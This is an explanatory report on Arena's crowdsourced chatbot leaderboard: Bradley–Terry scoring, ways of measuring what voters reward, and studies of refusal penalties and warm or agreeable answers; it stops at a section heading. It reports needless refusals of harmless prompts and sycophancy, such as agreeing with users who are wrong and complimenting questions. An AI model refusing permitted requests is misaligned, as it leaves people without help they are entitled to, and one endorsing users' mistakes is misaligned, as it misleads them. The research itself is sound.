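# Refusals, agreeableness and style effects in crowdsourced chatbot leaderboard votes

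## How do votes become a ranking, and how can researchers tell what voters reward?

Arena is a public website that ranks AI chatbots by popular vote. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed chatbots answer it, and the visitor picks the answer they prefer. A statistical model turns millions of these choices into a ranking, which AI developers follow closely.

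Voters may prefer an answer because it is more accurate or useful, but also because it is longer, better laid out or friendlier, or because the other chatbot declined to help. Their reasons matter beyond the leaderboard because developers also use the votes as preference data (records of which of two answers a person chose) to train new models. Judging whether the votes show that people want an assistant that refuses, corrects or disagrees with them first requires knowing what a voter does.

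### One battle

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the platform's founding paper, describes how a single comparison, called a "battle", works. Users can type any prompt they like. The system picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The user then votes for one of them, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". Users who can't decide can keep talking to both models before voting, but conversations are usually short, averaging 1.3 turns in the votes up to January 2024. In a typical vote, the person who wrote the prompt therefore compares just one reply from each model.

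A voter may click "Tie" because both models handled an easy question equally well, or "Both are bad" because both got it wrong or both refused. Many analyses merge these two kinds of tie. Together they make up over a third of Arena's data, so whether an analyst counts them matters.

Arena reveals the models' names as soon as the user votes. Its *FAQ* says that only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, and that the site draws a new pair of models after every vote, even within the same chat. Some users try to get round the anonymity by asking a model its name. Arena discards these conversations, which account for under 4% of votes according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It also keeps only a limited sample of the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and since September 2025 it has excluded users whose voting looks statistically arbitrary.

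Another filter from the same month removes mistaken image requests from Arena's text ranking. People had been asking for pictures in the text-only part of the site, where a model could do little except explain that it can't draw. Such a reply is a technical refusal, in which the model declines because it lacks the ability, access or information, whereas an ethical refusal is made on moral, legal or safety grounds. Older sets of votes may still contain these requests.

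Since May 2026, Arena has also counted a second stream of votes. In March it had begun turning a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. The user picks one answer or skips, and Arena discards the skips, so this stream contains no ties. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same developer as the model they had just been talking to. Arena now estimates both biases and removes them from the scores. The left-hand advantage shows that voters can respond to something unrelated to the quality of the answer.

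### A student project that became a company

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley began collecting votes in April 2023. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, covering more than 50 models. The team turned the project into a company, now called Arena, in 2025. It sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users, and these sales had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena now runs separate rankings for images, video, coding and several other uses. On 22 November, the text ranking alone covered 427 models and was based on 9.2 million votes (Arena,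 2026).

The voters are unpaid volunteers, but their votes influence AI companies. In a 2025 introduction to the site, LMArena told them that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained" and which models companies release. Developers can also enter unreleased models under code names and receive some of the data from the votes, so they can learn what voters like before a launch. A high rank is good publicity, and LMArena's paying customers include the companies it ranks.

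### From votes to scores

Ranking models by win rate, the share of battles each one wins, fails because models face different opponents. Arena shows new and leading models more often than others, so a model that mostly faces leading models could win half its battles and still be better than one that wins 60% against weak opponents.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, deals with this by giving every competitor a single number for strength. The chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their numbers. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

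P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

When the strengths are equal, the formula gives A a one-half probability of winning. As A's strength rises above its opponent's, that probability rises towards one along an S-shaped curve. Fitting the formula means finding the set of strengths that makes all the observed votes together most probable. As a result, a win over a strong opponent raises a model's estimated strength more than a win over a weak one. The probabilities depend only on differences in strength, so researchers can fix one model's strength at zero and measure the others relative to it.

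Arena originally used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. Elo suits human players because their form changes, but a particular version of a chatbot mostly stays the same, so it makes more sense to use all the votes together. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry because it gives better statistical estimates.

The published numbers still look like chess ratings. Arena multiplies the fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, a change it describes as purely cosmetic. The result is the Arena Score. On the chess convention, which works in powers of ten, a gap between two scores converts into a win probability like this:

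P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes in which the user picks a winner, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 0.64.

Gaps at the top are much smaller than that. On 22 November 2026 the first-placed model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points, and the fifteenth, Muse Spark 1.2, had 1,493. By the same formula, a 34-point lead means winning about 55% of decided votes. The lead over second place was 7 points, which means winning about 51%. So a habit of tone or layout that swung one vote in twenty against every opponent would be worth roughly the gap between fifteenth place and first.

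Chance also matters at this scale. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. With 1,000 decided votes between evenly matched models, sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way, or about 20 points of Arena Score. Most models collect far more votes, which shrinks the margin. Arena prints a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst places the model could hold given every model's margin of error. The best possible place is one plus the number of models whose whole margin lies above its own. Two models whose spreads overlap count as tied, even though the table lists one above the other.

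Collecting more votes wouldn't fix every problem, because giving each model a single strength assumes that preferences line up in one order, and they may not. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that preferences between chatbots can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They also note that a model that beats every rival head to head may still fail to come first in a Bradley–Terry ranking. The score is also an average over whoever voted and whatever they asked. When the researchers split Arena's votes by the language of the prompt, the model that did best overall fell markedly short for speakers of some languages.

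The ranking also doesn't show why voters prefer one model to another. If a model gains 30 points, the ranking alone can't show whether it became more knowledgeable or started using more bullet points. To find out, researchers have to go back to the individual battles.

### The public vote data

Arena publishes only a fraction of its votes. Three releases of text battles have supported much of the outside research:

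| Release | Approximate size | When users cast the votes |
|---|---|---|
| First large release | 57,000 battles | Before its publication in 2024 |
| "100k" | 100,000 battles | June to August 2024 |
| "140k" | 140,000 battles | April to July 2025 |

Each record lists the two models, their answers and the voter's choice. LMArena has also published the code that computes its leaderboards, using the 140k release as the worked example, so anyone can rebuild a ranking from such records.

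Together, the three public datasets contain around 300,000 battles, about 3% of the number used for the current text ranking. Every model in the top fifteen in November 2026 joined the ranking after the 140k release ended, so the public data show how people voted on earlier chatbots, which may have refused more or less often than today's and written in a different style.

Votes also can't show whether people like a trait unless the two answers differ in it. If both models refuse, or neither does, the vote can't show whether people mind refusals. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) call the traits that vary between paired answers "measurable preferences" and those that correlate with winning or losing "expressed preferences". A trait that all chatbots share therefore can't be a measurable preference, however much people like or hate it.

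### Comparing win rates

The simplest way to find out what voters reward is to sort answers into types and compare how often each type wins. An analyst might label each answer as a refusal, an ordinary reply or a disclaimer, which states a concern or limit but still attempts the task. The drop in win rate associated with refusing is called the refusal penalty.

A win rate is easy to read, but it depends heavily on whether the total includes ties. Suppose a certain type of answer appears in 100 battles and wins 40, loses 25 and ties 35. Its win rate is 40% with ties included and about 62% without them. Both figures are valid, but a win rate that includes ties shouldn't be compared with one that excludes them.

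The comparison can also mislead because the types of answer don't occur at random. Refusals, for example, cluster on certain requests, and some models refuse far more than others. If a weak model refuses often, its refusals will lose partly because the model would have lost anyway. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing answers to similar prompts or by adjusting for the strength of the models. When they need to adjust for several factors at once, a regression is easier.

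### Regressing votes on features

A regression estimates how much each feature contributes to the chance of winning, holding the others constant. The Bradley–Terry model is a regression whose only inputs are the identities of the two models, so researchers can easily add others. To separate style from substance, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, added answer length and counts of headings, bold text and list items.

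Researchers who decide in advance which features to count, such as length, may miss others that voters care about. Movva and colleagues set out to find the features automatically from the answers themselves. They used Arena votes and six other datasets, and first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and coding, so their results concern more open-ended requests.

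Movva and colleagues first convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. The result captures how the two answers differ, but not in a form people can read, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a limited set of building blocks. They allow 32 blocks per dataset, with about four active for any one pair and the rest at zero. Because the network can use so few, each block tends to represent a contrast that recurs across pairs, such as one answer using emojis and the other not.

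To name each block, the researchers give a language model five pairs of answers in which the block is strongly active and ask what distinguishes them. To check the description, they have a second language model mark which answer in each of 300 other pairs shows the feature more, using only that description. If its marks don't track the block's actual values closely enough to rule out chance, they drop the feature.

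Only then do the votes come in. For each feature separately, Movva and colleagues fit

P(first answer wins) = σ(α + βz + γx)

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, z measures how much more the first answer shows the feature than the second, and x is the difference in word count. The number of interest is β, which reflects what the feature adds at equal length. The equation includes x because many features, such as worked examples or long lists, also make an answer longer.

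The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is easier to interpret. This is the average difference in the first answer's predicted chance of winning between cases where it shows the feature more and cases where the second answer does, with length held constant. For example, a change of −10 points could mean that the first answer has a 45% chance of winning when it shows the feature more and a 55% chance when the second answer does.

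Across the datasets, predictions of voters' choices based on 32 features scored 0.672 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A reward model, which is trained on preference data to predict which answer people will prefer, scored 0.766. The features' score is respectable for such a short list, but it leaves a good deal of voters' behaviour unexplained. In one of the other datasets, annotators had written down why they chose as they did. About 60% of their explanations matched at least one of the features active in that pair of answers, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

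The embeddings cover the answers without the prompts, so a feature such as refusing can include both refusals to help with a crime and refusals to answer harmless questions. The equation controls for length but not for which models wrote the answers, so the estimated effect of a trait common among strong models can partly reflect their other qualities.

### Asking a language model to label traits

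The third approach starts from a list of named traits and uses an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater, to decide which answer shows each trait more. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a public toolkit for this in *Feedback Forensics*. They gathered traits such as being more concise, sounding more confident and refusing to answer from earlier research, online discussion and automated searches of preference data. For every pair of answers and every trait, the judge picks one answer, both or neither. The toolkit then compares the judge's picks with the human votes.

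It sums up the comparison in a number called strength, which is the product of two others. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one answer over the other. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Because the toolkit shuffles the order of the answers, chance agreement is one half. If voters always chose the answer with the trait, kappa would be 1. If they always chose the other, it would be −1, and if the trait made no difference it would be 0. So

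strength = κ × relevance

Because strength is kappa multiplied by relevance, a rare trait that voters usually reject can have the same strength as a common trait that they reject only slightly more often than they choose. In an invented set of 1,000 battles, all with a clear winner, the judge finds that one answer refuses more than the other in 100 battles, and voters choose the answer that refuses more in only 20 of those. Observed agreement is 0.2, kappa is −0.6 and relevance is 0.1, so strength is −0.06. Another trait separates the answers in 900 of the battles, and voters choose the answer that has it in 420 of those. Kappa is only about −0.07, but relevance is 0.9, so strength is again −0.06.

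So a trait can have a small strength because voters barely notice it, or because they strongly dislike it but seldom see it. The combined number is useful to a developer deciding what to change across a whole product, but kappa or a plain win rate better shows how voters react when a model does refuse. Strength also doesn't adjust for length. If detailed answers tend to be both longer and better formatted, both traits will score well, and strength won't separate their effects as Movva and colleagues' regression tries to.

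The results also depend heavily on the AI model used as the judge. Findeis and colleagues compared AI labels with human ones before choosing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method's advantage is that its traits have plain meanings from the start, whereas researchers describe a sparse autoencoder's features only after finding them, and those descriptions may fit loosely.

### Correlation and cause

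All three approaches show which traits are correlated with winning, but not whether a trait caused the win, as both research teams acknowledge about their own work. For example, an answer with neat headings may come from a model that is also better informed, and voters may be responding to the information. Controlling for length or model strength rules out some other explanations, but not those that nobody measured. A stronger test would be to change one thing about an answer and ask people to choose again. Arena's ordinary battles don't do this because they compare whole answers from different models.

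This distinction matters less for training because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature from preference data whether or not that feature influenced the voters. If winning answers tend to have headings, a model trained on them may well produce more headings, even if voters didn't care about the layout.

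## How much does a refusal cost in votes?

In a study of nearly 50,000 Arena battles, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against answers that fulfilled the request, counting ties in the total. Technical refusals, longer refusals and refusals of clearly harmful requests did less badly.

### Sorting 100,000 answers

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used a 2024 public release of Arena votes from 57,477 battles. Pasch dropped the battles with more than one prompt, about 14% of the total, because users who keep talking may rephrase the request or try to trick a model into complying. That left 49,938 battles, each with one prompt and two answers.

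Pasch sorted the answers into five types. Most are ordinary answers, which neither refuse nor hedge. A model that won't explain how to hack a computer gives an ethical refusal, and one that can't quote the gold price because it has no live data gives a technical refusal. The other two types are ethical and technical disclaimers, where the model adds a caveat but still answers. For example, it might say that it doesn't encourage gambling and then supply the betting formula, or say that it can't predict Real Madrid's line-up and then suggest a likely one. If a refusal mentions both ethics and ability, Pasch counts it as ethical. An answer that turns down the request but offers a legal alternative still counts as a refusal.

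To find examples, Pasch searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI model", which turned up about 6,700 battles. Pasch hand-labelled the 3,500 answers in 1,750 of these battles and used them to train RoBERTa, a small language model that is good at classifying text. RoBERTa correctly classified 88% of the labelled answers held back for testing. Pasch then used it to classify the whole dataset.

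The 12% error rate matters because only 2.7% of the answers were ethical refusals. If even a small share of ordinary answers were mislabeled as refusals, they would make up a noticeable part of that group. Ordinary answers win far more often, so these mistakes would raise the measured win rate of refusals, and the true penalty may be somewhat larger than the measured one.

### Wins, losses and ties

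The last column below leaves out the ties and shows the share of decided votes that each type won.

| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
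| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |

Out of every 100 battles, ethical refusals won 8, lost 51 and tied 41. They won about 14% of the battles in which the voter picked a winner (8 of 59). A model would be expected to win that share against an opponent whose Arena Score is about 320 points higher.

A model's overall score falls much less, because most prompts don't provoke a refusal. Suppose two models are evenly matched whenever both answer, but one refuses 5% of prompts that the other answers. If the refusing model wins 14% of decided votes on those prompts, its overall share falls from 50% to about 48%, which lowers its score by roughly 12 points. That loss is modest, but larger than the leading model's advantage over second place in November 2026.

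Ethical refusals also tied more often than ordinary answers did. The most likely reason is that when one model refuses a request, the other often does too, which leaves voters little basis for choosing. Pasch's figures combine the two kinds of tie, so they don't show whether voters approved of both refusals or found both useless.

The regressions fit this explanation. Across all battles, answer type, answer length and model identity together explain only 1% of the variation in ties, but a similar regression on ethical refusals explains 42%. Whether a refusal ends in a tie seems to depend heavily on how the other model responded.

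Ethical refusals won 8% of battles overall but only 4% of those against ordinary answers, so roughly half or more of their wins came against opponents that had also refused or had added a disclaimer. When both models refused, a vote for the more courteous refusal isn't evidence that the voter would rather be refused than helped.

### Adjusting for the models and their opponents

Pasch ran a linear regression that controlled for which models were competing, the length of both answers, how closely each matched the prompt, and whether the opponent refused. In this regression, with ties included in the total, win rates were about 37 percentage points lower for ethical refusals and about 21 points lower for technical refusals. Loss rates were 32 and 16 points higher, respectively, and the remaining 5 points or so in each case were extra ties.

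The adjusted penalty for ethical refusals is larger than the raw gap of 28 points between them and ordinary answers, probably because their opponents often refused too. An ordinary answer in the same battles would therefore have faced unusually weak competition. The regression implies that it would have won about 45% of them, while the refusals won 8%.

Pasch suggests that voters find technical refusals more understandable and may see ethical ones as evasive or patronising. That may be right, but the two kinds of refusal also respond to different requests. A model that admits it doesn't know today's gold price may lose few votes because its rival's figure is probably out of date or invented. Movva and colleagues found that answers falsely claiming to be able to make images did no better than answers admitting they couldn't, and the false claims had a win rate 3 points lower, excluding ties.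 To learn whether moral reasons themselves put voters off, researchers would need to show people the same request refused for different reasons.

### Caveats cost less than refusals

Disclaimers carried a much smaller penalty than refusals in Pasch's regression, at 7 points for ethical disclaimers and 10 for technical ones. The win rate for ethical disclaimers in the table above is slightly higher than that of ordinary answers, but it includes wins against models that had refused outright. Against ordinary answers, ethical disclaimers won 27% of battles and technical disclaimers 25%, again counting ties.

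Labels from a separate set of votes also suggest that voters don't much mind moral commentary. Findeis and colleagues had an LLM judge compare answers in 10,000 English-language battles from the summer of 2024. When one answer included more ethical considerations, voters chose it about 49% of the time, excluding ties. When one answer acknowledged its limits or uncertainty more, they chose it about 41% of the time, close to Pasch's 43% for technical disclaimers.

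Voters penalize caution more when it affects the whole answer. Movva and colleagues identified a trait they describe as cautious, noncommittal framing, which includes disclaimers, hypothetical wording and attributing views to other people. At equal length and with ties excluded, this framing lowered the win rate by 21 points. A short warning before a useful answer probably does little harm, but hedging that leaves the user without a clear answer does much more.

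### Does a better refusal lose less?

Pasch tested two features of refusals, their length and how closely they matched the prompt. He measured the match by using a language model to convert the prompt and the answer into embeddings and calculate how similar they were. A stock apology scores lower than a refusal that discusses what the user asked for, because the apology could follow almost any request.

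Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher, and those one standard deviation higher in similarity had a win rate 1.6 points higher. For technical refusals, the same increase in similarity was associated with a win rate 2.5 points higher, but length made no significant difference.

Few refusals could gain the full 9 points. The standard deviation appears to cover all answers, and refusals vary much less in length, so a typical refusal would have to become very long. Length is also a crude measure of how good an explanation is. Some of the longest "refusals" may be disclaimers that the classifier mislabelled, which would have done better because they gave some help.

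*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) tested explanations more directly. People used an assistant that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often, and the refusals came either with or without an explanation. When refusals were occasional, explanations raised average satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. The benefit depended on how often the assistant refused. Even with explanations, people who met refusals were slightly less satisfied on average, across all the answers they saw, than people who met none.

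Those refusals were admissions of inability, so the result may not apply to ethical refusals. But user studies generally find that people prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives to bare denials, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), and Pasch's results are consistent with this. Better wording seems to reduce the penalty, but these studies don't suggest that it could make a refusal as popular as an answer.

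### Justified and needless refusals

A voter who rejects a refusal to explain bomb-making wants something different from one who rejects a refusal to tell a harmless joke. Pasch separated such cases by running the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags text involving violence, hate, self-harm, sex or illegal activity. The tool flagged the prompts behind 796 of the 2,655 ethical refusals, or 30%. The unflagged prompts included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

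| Prompt | Ethical refusals | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% | about 20% |
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% | about 11% |

Multiplying the loss rates by the number of refusals gives about 340 losses on prompts that the moderation tool flagged and 1,020, or about three-quarters of the total, on prompts it did not flag. If most of the refusals on unflagged prompts were needless, developers could avoid many lost votes without making their models more dangerous.

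Needless refusals of unflagged prompts can't explain the whole penalty, however. Ethical refusals of flagged prompts still lost about four times as often as they won.

Pasch concludes that voters accept refusals more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate, but the opposing models' behaviour could explain some of the difference. Flagged prompts produced more ties, probably because both models refused more often, and a refusal does better against another refusal than against a real answer. When the tool flagged a prompt as illicit, for example, ethical refusals tied 51% of their battles and lost only 34%. Comparing only battles in which the other model complied would better show whether voters are more tolerant, but Pasch's breakdown by prompt combines all opponents.

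The results for individual categories are even weaker. Ethical refusals had their highest win rate, 17%, on prompts flagged as hate speech, but that is only about seven wins out of 41 refusals. Pasch also reports identical win, loss and tie rates for sexual and violent prompts, which may be a copying error, since one group contains 42 refusals and the other 234.

A moderation flag also doesn't reliably show whether a model should have refused. Moderation tools can miss a dangerous request that is worded innocently, and they can flag a violent scene in a novel. *WildReward* (2026) describes a more direct method, designed for everyday conversations with chatbots. An LLM judge checks whether the model refused and, if it did, labels the refusal justified or false depending on whether the request was harmful.

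This method still depends on a definition of harm. The judge's instructions list sexual content as harmful and creative writing as harmless, so the judge could give a refusal to write an erotic story either label. People who disagree about what a chatbot should write will also disagree about how many of its refusals are needless, even if they accept the same votes.

### Why do three studies give such different figures?

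Pasch's estimate of 37 points is one of three common measures of the penalty. Movva and colleagues estimate that refusing lowers the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any Arena trait they identified. Findeis and colleagues give refusing a strength of only −0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. The studies use different units, but each result can be converted into the share of decided votes that the refusing answer won.

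| Study | Headline figure | Treatment of ties | Refusing answer's share of decided votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasch | −37 points | Counted in the total | 14%, before adjustment |
| Movva and colleagues | −31 points | Excluded | About 35% |
| Findeis and colleagues | −0.05 strength | Excluded | About 12.5% |

Findeis and colleagues' strength figure is tiny because it is kappa multiplied by relevance, and refusals are rare. By their judge's labels, one answer refused more than the other in only 7% of battles, which gives a relevance of 0.07. In those battles, kappa was −0.75, which means voters chose the answer that refused more about one time in eight. Multiplying the two gives a strength of −0.05.

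More structured formatting, by contrast, has a strength of 0.17. Its kappa is only 0.24, but the two answers differed on it in 71% of battles. Across the whole platform, formatting is more strongly associated with votes than refusals are. But when only one model in a battle refuses, the refusal predicts the loser much better than formatting does.

Pasch's 14% and Findeis and colleagues' 12.5% are close, even though they used different vote releases and identified refusals differently. In a check on 101 battles, the LLM judge agreed with human labels 97% of the time on whether refusing distinguished the two answers. Labelling errors therefore seem unlikely to explain much of the result.

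Movva and colleagues found a milder penalty than Pasch did, although their figures of 31 and 37 points look similar. The 31 points are the gap between the two answers' chances of winning, so the refusing answer would win about 35% of decided votes and its opponent 65%.

The main reason is probably that their trait covers more than outright refusals. It distinguished the answers in 16% of battles, but a separate check found an explicit refusal in only 8.8% of the dataset. At least 45% of the battles behind the estimate therefore contained no explicit refusal, and the answers must have differed in subtler ways, such as one model avoiding part of the request. Movva and colleagues also adjust for answer length. Refusals are usually short and voters tend to prefer longer answers, so the adjustment removes part of the disadvantage a typical refusal has in practice.

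The better estimate for a plain refusal is 12% to 14% of decided votes. The 35% figure is for a broader reluctance to do what the user asked.

### When voters choose the unsafe answer

Movva and colleagues looked at the battles in which their refusal trait was most pronounced. Typically, one model had correctly refused an offensive request and the other had complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the model that complied.

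Answers that avoided sexual or intimate descriptions also had a lower win rate, by 14 points at equal length and excluding ties. Many models refuse sexual requests, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for refusing, and it didn't change when they removed every battle containing an explicit refusal. Some voters apparently preferred the more sexual of two answers even when both models had complied.

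The evidence on sexual content is mixed, however. Another trait, producing explicit or erotic material instead of refusing, changed the win rate by only 1 point. The researchers' automatic descriptions of traits are approximate, and these two overlap, so the 14-point figure is less certain than the refusal penalty.

The four "unsafe" examples that Movva and colleagues print are all requests for fiction, including crude or sexual stories and an interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. Preferring lurid fiction is different from preferring help with a crime, but a model trained on the votes may not learn the distinction. Movva and colleagues regard such votes as a safety problem for training, and they tested how reversing them changes the ranking.

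Findeis and colleagues' labels cover a more general kind of harm. When their judge found that one answer contained less harmful information, voters chose it in only about a third of decided votes. When one answer was more offensive, voters chose it about 87% of the time. But the answers differed in offensiveness in only 70 of 10,000 battles, and in harmfulness in about 6% of them.

Other groups of people have judged refusals quite differently. Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic built to train helpful and harmless assistants, answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing had a win rate 14 points lower. Findeis and colleagues found that the answer that refused more won about 59% of decided votes in MultiPref, where experts and non-experts compared answers to prompts from several sources, but about a third in PRISM, whose participants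 discussed controversial and value-laden subjects.

The datasets differ in their prompts, models and instructions for human judges, so the contrast doesn't prove that Arena attracts unusually permissive users. A refusal in PRISM may mean declining to give an opinion on abortion, while one in Arena may mean declining to write pornography. Still, the results show that people don't always prefer compliance. Arena's 12% to 14% reflects only its own visitors' choices on the requests they made.

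### Refusals by newer models

Most of this evidence comes from votes cast in 2024 or earlier. Movva and colleagues include votes up to July 2025 but pool them with votes from 2024, so their estimate can't show whether the penalty has changed.

When Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 of the votes against refusals and recalculated the scores, newer and higher-ranked models tended to lose more points. The researchers take this to mean that those models refuse less often, since a model gains from the original votes when it complies and its rival refuses.

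There may be few refusals left to cut on everyday requests. Findeis and colleagues gave 500 Arena prompts to ten models, including GPT-5.3-Chat, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared their answers with those of the older GPT-4o. The strength of refusing stayed between −0.02 and 0.02 for all ten, so none refused noticeably more or less than GPT-4o. But the researchers had removed offensive prompts and left out a small number of failed, refused or empty responses, so the test doesn't measure how the models handle the requests that provoke most justified refusals.

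Current models may word their refusals in a way that voters dislike. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to classify 3,200 responses and found that most models justify their refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the user. In Pasch's data, voters punished ethical refusals more than any other kind. It is not known whether they still do.

The average penalty for refusing could also fall even if voters remained just as likely to choose a model that complied over one that refused. If developers eliminate needless refusals, those that remain will mostly concern harmful requests, which rival models are more likely to refuse as well. More of these battles would then end in ties, which would lower the average penalty.

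## Do voters reward agreement, praise and a warm tone?

Arena's voters tend to choose enthusiastic answers over flat ones, and answers that agree with them over those that don't. Both tendencies are much weaker than voters' dislike of refusals. Politeness makes almost no difference on Arena, and compliments make only a little. The clearest sign that voters favour sycophancy is on moral questions, where they lean towards the more supportive answer even when the user's claim is wrong.

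### Four kinds of agreeableness

Suppose a user pastes in a poem, says it is ready to publish and asks for a title. Supplying a title is compliance, sounding cheerful is warmth, calling the poem beautiful is praise, and agreeing that it is ready is endorsement of the user's view. Praise and endorsement are sycophantic if the poem doesn't deserve them. Both curt and friendly answers can endorse a mistake or point it out.

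Researchers don't always measure agreement, praise and warmth separately. Anthropic, in a report quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), used a single classifier to judge whether its chatbot pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) instead had a language model rate flattery and agreement on separate nine-point scales. Ordinary users may not notice all these distinctions. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) says that earlier categories of sycophancy came from theory, and that nobody had tested whether people see them as distinct.

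Findeis and colleagues used an LLM judge to label 40 traits in all, and their labels come closest to separating the four kinds on Arena. The last column below shows the share of decided votes that went to the answer with more of the trait, calculated from their kappa figures.

| Kind | Trait | Battles in which the answers differed | Chosen, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Follows the requested format more strictly | 26% | 64% |
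| Warmth | More enthusiastic | 18% | 59% |
| Warmth | More empathetic | 26% | 54% |
| Warmth | Friendlier | 36% | 53% |
| Warmth | More polite | 42% | 51% |
| Praise | Compliments the user's question | 17% | 57% |
| Endorsement | Agrees more with the user | 11% | 66% |
| Endorsement | Reinforces the user's beliefs more | 5% | 68% |
| Endorsement | Agrees even if the user is wrong | 5% | 65% |

The evidence that voters reward compliance is stronger than the table suggests, because refusals lose about seven in eight decided votes. The evidence on praise is the thinnest and rests on a single trait, which covers compliments on the question ("Great question!") but not on the user's work or character. Arena's voters also seem less swayed by such compliments than some others. In MultiPref, the answer that complimented the question won about 74% of decided votes.

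Endorsement has the highest percentages, but some of that may reflect compliance with requests. If one model refuses a request and the other helps, a judge could reasonably decide that the helpful one "agrees more with the user". If a fifth of the battles behind the 66% figure were like this, excluding them would lower the share to about 60%.

The labels are also less certain for agreement and praise than for refusals. Findeis and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on only ten traits, which did not include agreement or praise. These figures also don't adjust for length, so an enthusiastic answer may win some of its votes because it is longer.

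### Arena's analysis of tone

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues used Arena's votes to estimate how much tone matters. They had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each conversation and give the chatbot's tone one of five labels. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, "positive" meant friendly and supportive, "neutral" meant calm and factual, "negative" meant slightly dismissive or mildly critical, and "very negative" meant angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive. They told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful the subject was, so a friendly answer about a funeral could still count as positive.

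The researchers then added the tone labels and an emoji count to the regression that Arena already used to adjust for length and formatting. They also ran a version with only the tone labels and emoji count. A positive coefficient means the feature is associated with winning.

| Feature | Coefficient with length and formatting included | Coefficient with emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
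| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Number of emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Very positive answers did best and mildly negative ones did worst, but the effect was modest. The coefficient for a very positive tone was about the same as the one for headings, while the coefficient for length, 0.238, was about eight times as large. Emojis had almost no effect of their own.

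The second column also shows that length and formatting account for part of the apparent reward for warmth. Without them in the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone is nearly 50% larger, and the one for a positive tone is about 80% larger. Warm answers must therefore tend to be longer or more heavily formatted, and voters like those features too.

Chen and colleagues also published the raw results for each pairing of tones. The table below shows how often an answer with the tone on the left beat one with the tone at the top. The two figures for each pairing add up to 100%, so the totals appear to exclude ties.

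| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very negative** | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| **Negative** | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| **Neutral** | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| **Positive** | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| **Very positive** | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These are raw win rates, so they also reflect length, formatting and the quality of the models that happen to write cheerfully. A 64% win rate corresponds to a 100-point lead in Arena Score, but a developer couldn't expect to gain 100 points by making a chatbot more cheerful.

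The results for negative answers probably also include some of the refusal penalty. Gemini had no separate label for refusals, and a curt refusal fits the description "slightly dismissive". Refusals lose so heavily that even a few would lower those results.

### Why very negative answers sometimes win

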